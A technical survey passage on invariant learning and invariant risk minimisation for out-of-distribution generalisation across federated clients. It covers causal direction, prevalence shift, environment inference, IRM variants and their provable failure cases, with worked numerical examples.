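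In many tasks the first arrow points the other way, so that the label causes both features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of a handwritten digit, where the intention to write a 7 produces the image. Similarly, pneumonia causes a cloudy patch on an X-ray. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) points out that the label then has no direct causes among the features, so a model restricted to direct causes has no features to use. $P(x|y)$, how the disease shows up in images, is stable, while $P(y|x)$ can change with prevalence.

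The causal direction between image and label can depend on where the label came from. The disease caused the image if a laboratory test confirmed the pneumonia, but when the label records what a radiologist concluded from the image, the image caused the label.

### What real clients need to have in common

Invariant learning assumes that an invariant feature exists and predicts the label well enough to be useful. *Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* (2025), for example, assumes that inputs have one part that is consistent across all clients and another that varies from client to client. The appearance of an infected lung is a plausible candidate for the consistent part. But ignoring everything else can reduce accuracy. In the colour example, a model that uses only shape is less accurate at both clients than one that uses colour. Requiring features to be invariant across all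 clients also excludes any feature that is stable at just one of them.

Shortcuts have to vary between clients. If every hospital X-rayed its sickest patients in bed with the same portable machine, traces of that machine could predict illness equally well everywhere and would pass as an invariant feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that too little variation between environments makes it statistically impossible to recover the invariant features. In an extreme case from Peters and colleagues, every subset of the features passes as invariant when the environments are identical and all variables are jointly normal. Researchers who simulate clients by dividing a dataset at random create this problem, because every client's data then follows the same distribution. The number of environments also matters. In an example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of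 Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of features passed as invariant with two environments, and adding a third environment ruled out one of the sets.

Invariant learning assumes that new clients differ from the participating ones in the same ways as the participating ones differ from each other. Some assumption about new clients is needed because, as Jiang and Veitch note, one can always construct an environment where a given predictor does badly. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships*, expect their method to work at new clients whose distribution is a weighted sum of the participating clients' distributions. The weights must add up to one but can be negative, so the sum can lie far outside the range seen in training. In the colour example, −7 times the first client's distribution plus 8 times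 the second's describes a client where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. But no weighted sum produces a scanner mark that none of the participating clients has.

The clients' feature values have to overlap, because the condition compares environments only at values that occur in both. In the earlier scanner-mark example, each mark appears at only one hospital, so no value is shared and the mark satisfies the condition. Assigning each mark its own hospital's prevalence, 0.8 or 0.2, is the best a model that sees only the mark can do at either hospital. Any larger set of features that includes the mark satisfies the condition for the same reason. This is a serious weakness for medical images, which often reveal the hospital they came from. For linear classification, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that no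 method can guarantee success in new environments without assumptions about how their feature values overlap with those of the training environments.

Invariant learning also assumes that all clients label by the same rule. Peters and colleagues allow an environment to change anything except how the target arises. Suppose a feature identifies a disease perfectly, but one hospital mislabels 5% of its patients and another mislabels 20%. Patients with the feature then have the label with probability 0.95 at the first hospital and 0.80 at the second, so the feature is not invariant. The assumption is doubtful for the X-rays in the pneumonia study, whose labels came from different methods. Hospitals could test it by labelling a common set of images and comparing the results.

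### Treating each client as an environment

Invariant learning usually requires each example to be labelled with the environment it came from. *Invariant Federated Learning*, an EPFL project with Microsoft, proposed treating each client as a separate environment. *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) does the same. Its example is a group of hospitals that collect mammograms. The equipment, patients and prevalence of cancer differ between hospitals, but the features that reveal microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits in the breast, do not.

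A federation already keeps data from different sources apart, so it has environment labels without extra work, and nobody has to know in advance what the shortcut is. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the common practice of shuffling data from different sources together, because it destroys the information about which relations are stable.

However, a shortcut can go undetected when a client contains several environments. Suppose colour agrees with the label on 90% of images from one type of scanner and 80% of images from another, and two hospitals each take half their images with each type. Colour then agrees with the label 85% of the time at both hospitals, so it appears invariant, although comparing the scanners would have exposed the shortcut. *FedGMI* (2026) models clients as mixtures of two or three underlying distributions. Liu and colleagues treat each traffic sensor as an environment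 but acknowledge that a sensor records only some conditions. For example, a sensor whose traffic depends mostly on the weather may have little data on special events. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Personalized Causally Invariant Representations for Heterogeneous Federated Clients*, represent the client and the environment separately in their causal graphs and allow each client to have data from several environments.

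This kind of hidden variation affects the methods differently. In the two-scanner example, shape and colour pass the invariance test, both separately and together. Invariant causal prediction would keep neither, because neither appears in every subset that passes. A method that picks the most accurate predictor that passes would rely on colour.

Clients that share an environment provide no evidence about which features are stable, but chance differences between them can look like instability. If a feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in the long run, its agreement rate in a sample of 20 patients will typically be about 10 percentage points higher or lower. This is a particular problem for federations of phones, where each client may have few examples.

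### When prevalence differs between clients

Suppose a symptom occurs in 75% of the sick and 25% of the healthy at every hospital. If the prevalence of the disease is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patient with the symptom is sick:

$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.75\,\pi}{0.75\,\pi + 0.25\,(1-\pi)}$$

The probability that a patient with the symptom is sick is 0.75 where half the patients are sick and 0.43 where 20% are. At the prevalences in the pneumonia study, it would be 0.61 at Mount Sinai (34.2%) and 0.04 at the NIH (1.2%). The symptom therefore fails the invariance condition, even though the disease produces it in the same way everywhere.

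In the scanner-mark example, the condition gives the wrong result for both features. With prevalences of 80% at one hospital and 20% at the other, the probability of illness given a shape that suggests it is 0.92 at the first and 0.43 at the second. Shape alone therefore fails the condition, while the mark passes.

If the features cause the label by the same rule at every client, the problem does not arise. Prevalence then differs only because the features are more common at some clients than at others, and $P(y|x)$ is the same at all of them.

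The simplest remedy is to rebalance the data so that every client has the same prevalence. Grunenwald and colleagues did this when they tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the training objective that Arjovsky and colleagues built on the condition. They planted shortcuts in three sets of texts in three ways: the label generated the shortcut, a hidden common cause produced both, or the selection of examples linked them. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse than ERM. But in the scores from their tuning runs, ERM did better than IRM on all three sets of texts when the shortcut and the label had a hidden common cause. They note that the experiments do not show how IRM performs when prevalence varies.

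Rebalancing can discard a lot of data. A hospital with 10,000 images and a prevalence of 1.2% has 120 images of sick patients, so it would have to drop 9,760 images of healthy patients to balance the two groups. Tang and colleagues limit this loss by subsampling only for an auxiliary model that finds shortcuts. A model trained on balanced data also gives probabilities that suit a prevalence of 50%. It would give a patient with the symptom a probability of 0.75, and a hospital where 20% of patients are sick would need to know its prevalence to correct this to 0.43.

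Another remedy is to condition on the label, by requiring features to have the same distribution among the sick at every hospital, and likewise among the healthy. The symptom passes this test because it occurs in 75% of the sick at both hospitals. The scanner mark fails because every sick patient has it at one hospital and none has it at the other. Jiang and Veitch use a related method, which learns a stable part and an unstable part of the input together and penalises any remaining association between these parts among examples with the same label.

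Conditioning on the label does not remove the difference in prevalence. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that no transformation of the inputs can give features and labels the same joint distribution in two environments with different prevalences. A model that misclassifies 10% of the sick and 30% of the healthy is therefore wrong for 20% of patients where half are sick, but for 26% where a fifth are. Conditioning on the label can also leave very few people to compare, since a hospital with 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 1.2% has 12 sick patients.

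Both remedies can wrongly reject a feature if the features cause the label. Suppose a feature raises the probability of a positive label from 0.25 to 0.75 at every client, and 50% of examples have the feature at one client but only 10% at another. The feature satisfies the original condition. Positive labels make up 50% of examples at the first client and 30% at the second. Rebalancing the second client to 50% raises the probability of a positive label given the feature from 0.75 to 0.88 there, so the feature now fails. It also fails the test that conditions on the label, because it occurs in 75% of positive examples at the first client and 25% at the second.

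### Inferring environments from the data

When nobody has recorded the environments, a method can try to infer them. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposed a method, EIIL, that starts with an ordinary model trained by ERM. EIIL divides the training examples into two groups so that this model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible, then trains a new model with the groups as environments. If the first model relies entirely on a shortcut, the best division separates the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label from the rest. On the waterbird images, EIIL mostly put birds on their usual backgrounds in one group and birds on unusual backgrounds in the other, and worst-group accuracy rose by 18% relative to ERM.

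EIIL depends on its first model having learned the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that invariant features cannot be identified from pooled inputs and labels without further assumptions or information. In their counterexample, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. These data could come from two environments where shape agrees 75% of the time in both, while colour agrees 80% in one and 90% in the other. They could also come from two environments where colour agrees 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% in one and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical, so any method that uses only those data learns the same model in both cases, and that model relies on an unstable feature in at least one of them.

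They tested this on coloured digits, with the unstable feature agreeing with the label only 10% of the time in the test data:

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL slightly beat IRM when shape was the stable feature, even though IRM was given the true environments. But EIIL treats whatever the first model learned as the shortcut, so it failed when that model had learned the stable feature.

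Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. ZIN learns to divide the examples by this information in the way that most violates invariance, while training a model to keep the violation small. For this to work, the invariant features must stay invariant under every such division, and each shortcut must vary under at least one. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs, and smiling correlated with gender, ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one extra annotation, but reached 67.3% with seven, which included hair colour and glasses. When the task was to classify land cover from satellite data, ZIN's accuracy on a new continent was 66.1% with location as the extra information and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with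 climate to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

Each client's identity is information of this kind, and a federation often has scanner models and dates as well. But the extra information must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known. Client identity fails this condition when the label causes the features and prevalence differs between clients.

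## The IRM objective and its relatives

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) so that a neural network could learn features that satisfy the invariance condition.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a model into two parts. The representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, written $w \circ \Phi$. If $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ is the model's average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

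$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$

under the constraint that, for every environment $e$ and every classifier $\bar w$,

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi)\ \le\ R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)$$

The sum rewards accuracy. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ on the same features has a lower loss in any environment. Colour alone fails this constraint because the best classifier based on colour is 90% confident in one environment of the earlier example and 80% confident in the other.

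The problem is hard to solve because it has two levels. Checking a single $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for it in every environment, and all of those classifiers change whenever $\Phi$ does, which happens thousands of times when training a network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment.

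### From the constraint to IRMv1

An obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, fails in the earlier numerical example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and $w$ uses only the first. As $c$ shrinks toward zero, the best classifier compensates by putting a larger and larger weight on $cX_2$, so the distance grows without limit. The distance drops to zero only at $c = 0$, the solution IRM is meant to find, so gradient descent cannot reach it.

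For least squares, the best classifier $w$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. A better penalty is the squared length of the difference between the two sides. In the example it equals $100c^2$ in one environment and $400c^2$ in the other, so it falls smoothly to zero as the model drops $X_2$. The difference is half the gradient of the squared loss with respect to $w$, so the squared gradient can serve as the penalty for other losses.

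One loophole remains. Halving the features and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and a model can repeat this until the penalty is negligible. Fixing $w$ in advance closes the loophole. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for linear models $w$ can simply be the number 1, with $\Phi$ producing the whole prediction. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

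$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the model's output. When the label is 0 or 1, this output is the log-odds of label 1, so an output of 0 means a probability of 50% and an output of 1.10 means 75%. The number $w$ multiplies every output and is fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1}$ measures how the loss in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

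Raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident, and lowering it does the reverse. The penalty therefore measures whether a uniform change in confidence would reduce the loss in each environment. This is a weaker test than the original constraint. A model that outputs zero for every input has zero penalty, so only the loss term rules it out. Some models that rely on shortcuts also have zero penalty, depending on the data.

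### The coloured-digit experiment

The colour-and-shape example used so far is a simplified form of an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. They took images of handwritten digits and labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and 5–9 as 1. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so that even a classifier that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the final label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

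The penalty for a predictor that uses one feature is easy to compute. Suppose its output is $+c$ or $-c$, depending on the label that the feature points to, and let $p$ be the corresponding confidence. In an environment where the feature agrees with the label a fraction $a$ of the time, the gradient is $c(p-a)$ and the penalty is

$$c^2 (p-a)^2$$

On the pooled training data, the best colour-only predictor is 85% confident and has $c = 1.73$. It is 5 points underconfident in one environment and 5 points overconfident in the other, so its penalty is 0.0075 in each. The best shape-only predictor is 75% confident, which matches its accuracy in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The table also includes the predictor that ERM would choose given both features.

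| Predictor | Training loss, summed | Penalty, summed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.845 | 0.0150 | 10% |
| Colour and shape | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 10% |
| Shape only | 1.125 | 0 | 75% |

The penalties are small compared with the differences in loss, so shape alone beats this combination of colour and shape only if $\lambda$ is above about 62.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the images ten times with each method:

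| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, and its test accuracy was about 6 points lower than that of the model given no colour information. ERM's training accuracy was above 85%, the maximum achievable from colour and shape alone, so its network must have memorised some of the flipped labels.

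The result is sensitive to the details of training. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment, and IRM averaged 62.8% on the test images. The standard deviation across ten runs was 9.6 points, compared with the 2.5 points that Arjovsky and colleagues had reported.

### When to apply the penalty

A large $\lambda$ can stop a network from learning even the stable feature. Suppose a model uses only shape and its outputs start near zero. The penalty in each environment is zero when the output is zero and when it reaches 1.10, but it rises to 0.0041 in between. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, that peak adds 4.1 to the objective, while the loss falls by only 0.13, from 0.693 to 0.562. Gradient descent therefore leaves the outputs close to zero.

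*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives a more general account, using a model whose output depends on the product of two weights. Near zero, the loss changes with the square of the weights' size and the IRMv1 penalty with the fourth power, so the penalty hardly affects which features begin to grow, but it limits how much they grow.

The usual solution is to train with a small $\lambda$ first and then raise it sharply. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, tested when to raise it on coloured digits. The increase worked best after roughly 100 passes over the data, when the network had learned predictive features but had not yet begun to memorise training images. If the increase came too early, the penalty pushed the network towards a constant prediction. If it came too late, the network already fitted nearly every training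 image, so the losses and their gradients were close to zero and the penalty had little effect. With enough training, ERM alone made the penalty tiny, but the network still relied on colour.

Krueger and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen, which requires no test data. They derived this rule from the coloured-digit runs and say it needs checking on another task.

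Squaring a noisy gradient from a small batch overestimates the penalty on average, because the noise adds to the square. Arjovsky and colleagues instead compute the gradient on two separate batches from the same environment and multiply the results, which is correct on average. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for directions in a language model's internal representations that correspond to concepts, still uses this method in its IRM baseline. It raises the penalty weight from 1 to its final value partway through training and restarts the optimiser at that point.

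### V-REx: equal losses

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed, penalises differences in the loss itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big)$$

The colour-only predictor has a loss of 0.336 where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and 0.509 where it agrees 80% of the time, giving a variance of 0.0075. The shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.562 in both cases, so its variance is zero. On coloured digits, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, close to IRM's 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the accuracies in their comparison came from tuning on the test set.

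V-REx equalises losses to help the model extrapolate beyond the training environments. In the earlier example, weighting the first environment by −7 and the second by 8 gave a new environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The loss there is the same weighted sum of the training losses. For colour it is $-7 \times 0.336 + 8 \times 0.509$, or about 1.72. For shape it remains 0.562, because the training losses are equal and the weights add up to one. However, V-REx may raise the loss in the easier environment just to match the harder one.

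V-REx can work when the mix of inputs differs between training environments and IRM fails, but not reliably. Krueger and colleagues varied how often the two classes, certain digits or particular shades of each colour appeared in each environment. With a strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance in 340 randomly chosen training settings. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of settings when the imbalance was in classes, 23.7% when it was in digits and 2.0% when it was in shades.

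### IGA: equal gradients

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) compares the gradients of all the model's parameters instead of the gradient of a single multiplier. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[R^e\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \bar R(\theta)\big)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\nabla_\theta R^e(\theta)\big)$$

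where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\bar R$ for the average loss over environments. The second term takes the variance of each parameter's gradient across environments and adds up the variances. The first term is the loss after one further gradient step of size $\alpha$.

That extra step matters because the right predictor's gradients can differ between environments. In an example from Koyama and Yamaguchi, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ times a factor that varies between environments, plus noise. The stable prediction is $X_1$, but also using $X_2$ would lower the loss by an amount that depends on the environment, so the gradients differ. They are equal only when the weight on $X_1$ is 2 and the weight on $X_2$ is 0. A step with $\alpha = 0.5$ from those weights brings the weight on $X_1$ to 1. *Fishr* (2021) describes IGA simply as matching the environments'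 average gradients. If an implementation left out the extra step, a very large $\lambda$ would produce the prediction $2X_1$.

Koyama and Yamaguchi measured worst-environment accuracy on coloured digits at 62.0% for IGA, 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. In a harder version, a blue tint indicated whether the label matched the digit's shape or was reversed, and the tint's frequency varied between environments. IGA reached 59.4% and IRM 43.0%.

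They had to compute every gradient on the full dataset, because smaller batches made the variance estimate too noisy to train a good model. *Fishr* adds that with n environments, training takes about n + 1 times as long as ERM, which would be a heavy burden with many clients.

### When the label is noisier in one environment

V-REx can select a predictor that uses an effect of $Y$ where IRM would select one that uses its cause. In the earlier numerical example, the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If the variance of $X_1$ is instead fixed at 10 in both, predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ gives squared errors of 10 and 20, while predicting it from its effect $X_2$, whose own noise has a variance of 1, gives an error of 1 in both.

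| Prediction | V-REx: variance of losses | IRMv1: summed penalty | IGA: variance of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (the cause) | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| $X_2$ (the effect) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Only IRMv1 favours the cause, $X_1$. It gives $X_1$ no penalty because $X_1$ is the best prediction from the cause in both environments, however large the remaining error. No rescaling of the shortcut, $X_2$, removes its penalty in both environments, because the best multiple is 20/21 in one and 30/31 in the other. V-REx favours the shortcut because it penalises differences in error between environments, and the unavoidable error in predicting from $X_1$ differs between them.

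Krueger and colleagues derived this failure for V-REx and confirmed it in simulations. Subtracting each environment's variance in $Y$ from its loss did not help. Koyama and Yamaguchi assume that the whole distribution of the label given the stable features is the same in every environment, and their tests excluded problems that break this assumption.

IRM's advantage here depends on noise that leaves the average of $Y$ unchanged. Random errors in 0/1 labels change that average, so IRMv1 penalises the stable feature in the earlier example of two hospitals with different labelling errors.

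### IRM Games: best responses in an ensemble

Ahuja and colleagues avoid the penalty by giving each of the $m$ environments its own classifier $w^e$ and making predictions with the average of them all. Each classifier must be the best choice for its own environment, given the others:

$$w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e\Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\Big[\bar w + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\Big) \ \text{ for every } e$$

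Subject to this, $\Phi$ minimises the total loss of the ensemble. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that changing only one environment's classifier cannot lower that environment's loss.

Such an equilibrium gives an invariant predictor. Suppose some classifier $w'$ had a lower loss than the ensemble in environment $e$. Then $e$ could turn the ensemble into $w'$ by changing its classifier to $m w'$ minus the sum of the others. At equilibrium no such improvement exists, so the ensemble is optimal in every environment. The proof requires that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed.

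With colour as the only feature, there is no equilibrium. The best output is 2.20 in the first environment, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1.39 in the second, where it agrees 80% of the time. The first environment raises its weight until the average is 2.20, the second lowers its own until the average is 1.39, and this repeats indefinitely. Ahuja and colleagues saw similar oscillations on coloured pictures of clothing, where training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the ensemble relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly did not.

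They stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the curve, so the method needs a stopping rule, although it has no $\lambda$ to tune. On the clothing pictures, its better version reached a test accuracy of 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 55.3% and 12.4 points for IRM. On coloured digits, the better version averaged 59.9%, slightly below IRM, but its accuracy varied much less. The environments update one at a time, which would be slow with many clients, so Gupta and colleagues' federated version updates them simultaneously.

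### Information-bottleneck IRM: adding compression

A model can sometimes use a shortcut without raising the loss or the penalty. Suppose shape determines the label exactly, and a model outputs 10 times shape plus 5 times colour, each coded as +1 or −1. Every prediction is correct and confident, so the loss and the IRMv1 penalty are close to zero. But if a new scanner reduced the shape signal to less than half its usual strength, colour would determine the prediction.

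*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which proposed information-bottleneck IRM, adds a cost for the amount of information in the representation:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\, H^e(\Phi) \Big]$$

Here $H^e(\Phi)$ is the entropy of the representation in environment $e$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the compression. In the example, shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit when both labels are equally common. Shape and colour together have an entropy of 1.47 bits when they agree 90% of the time, so compression favours dropping colour. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from different sources, describes the method as a remedy for this situation, where the invariant features already contain all the information about the label. If the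 stable features are complicated, a large $\gamma$ could remove part of them too.

### Total variation and varying penalty weights

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect IRM with total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall, which image-processing methods minimise to remove noise. If the classifier varies with the environment, the IRMv1 penalty becomes the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier, which is one form of total variation. The proof assumes that the representation is uncorrelated with the environment. Training is supposed to achieve this, so the interpretation fits a successful model better than one that still relies on a shortcut.

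Lai and Wang propose a different form, which averages the sizes of the gradients before squaring:

$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|\,]\big)^2$$

If two environments have gradients of size 2 and 2, both forms give 4. If the sizes are 0 and 4, averaging the squares gives 8, but the new form still gives 4. The new form therefore penalises a large violation less when it is confined to one environment. On the coloured digits, the colour-only predictor has gradients of equal size in the two environments, so both forms give it the same penalty. Lai and Wang argue that their form allows more kinds of loss functions and favours a loss that stays constant over ranges of environments. They report results competitive with existing methods.

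*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) also presents a version for data without environment labels. Like ZIN, this version uses the division into environments that makes the penalty largest.

Choosing $\lambda$ remains a problem. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies the new penalty to model editing, which corrects particular answers of a trained model while leaving unrelated ones unchanged. It gives a counterexample in which no fixed $\lambda$ achieves the best worst-case result, and proves that a $\lambda$ that depends on the model's parameters can. This is an existence proof and does not give a practical way to set $\lambda$.

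### A correlation penalty for noisy inputs

Noise in the inputs, such as snow covering part of a dog in a photograph, can also make some environments harder than others. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, propose ICorr for this case:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e(\rho^e), \qquad \rho^e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(\Phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(x)])\,y\big]$$

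They call $\rho^e$ a correlation, but it is a covariance, since the formula does not divide by the spread of the outputs or labels. Noise that is independent of the label does not change $\rho^e$.

One test of ICorr used a two-feature version of coloured digits, with labels and features of +1 or −1. Shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, and colour agreed 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The features also carried a different amount of added noise in each environment. Shape's covariance with the label stayed at 0.8 in both environments, while colour's was 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other, so ICorr penalised only colour.

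When colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time in the test data, ICorr had a loss of 0.18, the same as the best invariant predictor, while ERM had a loss of 0.30. With unlimited penalty weights, IRMv1 and V-REx both predicted zero for every input, for a loss of 0.50. IRMv1 did so only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 40 million, so this collapse is unlikely in practice. At more ordinary weights, however, the noise could make IRMv1 rely more on colour. Even without noise, IRMv1 did worse than ERM in this example once the correlation between colour and label reversed.

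ICorr also favours the cause in the earlier regression example, because the covariance of $X_1$ with $Y$ is 10 in both environments, while that of $X_2$ is 20 in one and 30 in the other. But it does not solve the problem of unequal prevalence. ICorr penalises the symptom in the earlier example because the symptom's covariance with the disease is 0.5 where half the patients are sick and 0.32 where a fifth are.

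## Where the IRM objective provably fails

In the two-feature example above, IRMv1 did worse than ERM even without added noise. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analysed the same example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and showed that the penalty, not a shortage of data, causes this failure.

### Zero penalty without invariance

In this example, labels and features are +1 or −1, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The model outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is shape and $x_2$ is colour, and training uses squared loss. Let $a$ be shape's covariance with the label, which is 0.8, and let $b_e$ be colour's, which is 0.6 or 0.5. The IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$ is zero when

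$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b_e w_2$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives $2a\,w_1 w_2 = w_2$. This holds if $w_2 = 0, which gives either the intended predictor, with $w_1 = 0.8$, or the constant zero. It also holds if $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, and then $w_2$ is 0.33 or −0.33. The predictor with weights 0.625 and 0.33 uses colour, has zero penalty in both environments and fits the training data better than shape alone. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ therefore selects it.

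| Predictor | Loss, colour agrees 80% | Loss, colour agrees 75% | Loss, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, the predictor that IRMv1 selects is slightly overconfident when the two features agree (97.8% instead of 97.3%) and underconfident when they disagree (64.7% instead of 69.2%). These errors cancel in the gradient that IRMv1 penalises, because that gradient measures only the effect of scaling confidence uniformly. The original IRM constraint would reject this predictor, because that constraint lets a classifier correct each output value separately.

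Raising $\lambda$ makes the problem worse here by increasing the weight on colour from 0.25 under ERM to 0.33. Adding environments may not help either. The gradient changes linearly with colour's agreement rate, so a predictor with zero gradient at two rates has zero gradient at every rate, including 10%. Extra environments can only change which zero-penalty predictor has the lowest loss, and the shape-only predictor has the lowest loss only if colour's average agreement rate is between about 29% and 71%.

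The problem arises only when the stable feature, shape, is fairly reliable. With squared loss, the unwanted solutions appear when shape agrees with the label more than 85.4% of the time, and with logistic loss the threshold is about 92.3%. The original coloured-digit experiment could not have revealed the problem because its figure was 75%. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digits with rates that produce the unwanted solutions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM. The failure became clearer when they fed shape and colour into separate branches of the network. These cleaner features brought the network closer to the theory's bad solution, even though better starting features are a common suggestion for repairing IRM.

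Even with the original constraint, IRM can choose the wrong invariant predictor. In another example from the same paper, two features are equally reliable whenever they are present, but one is absent more often in some environments than in others. If that feature is present unusually often during training, IRM chooses it. The resulting predictor is hardly better than a constant in an environment where the feature is almost always absent.

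### As many shortcuts as environments

The original constraint also needs enough environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which a label $y$ of +1 or −1 shifts the average of every feature:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The stable features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ for the shortcuts $z_e$ vary between environments. The analysis assumes constant prevalence and unlimited data. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the model is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more environments than shortcut dimensions, except in degenerate cases. With fewer environments and linearly independent averages $\mu_e$, the optimum of the IRM objective uses shortcuts.

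A small example shows why. Suppose brightness and contrast are shortcuts, all noise has variance 1, and the averages are as follows:

| Hospital | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2*y* | *y* | 3*y* |
| B | *y* | 2*y* | 3*y* |

Brightness and contrast each vary between the two hospitals, but their sum has the same distribution given the label at both, so it satisfies the invariance condition. A stable feature with average *y* gives 84.1% accuracy, the sum alone gives 98.3%, and the two together give 99.0%, so IRM uses both the stable feature and the sum. At a new hospital where brightness averages −2*y* and contrast averages −*y*, that predictor is only 6.8% accurate.

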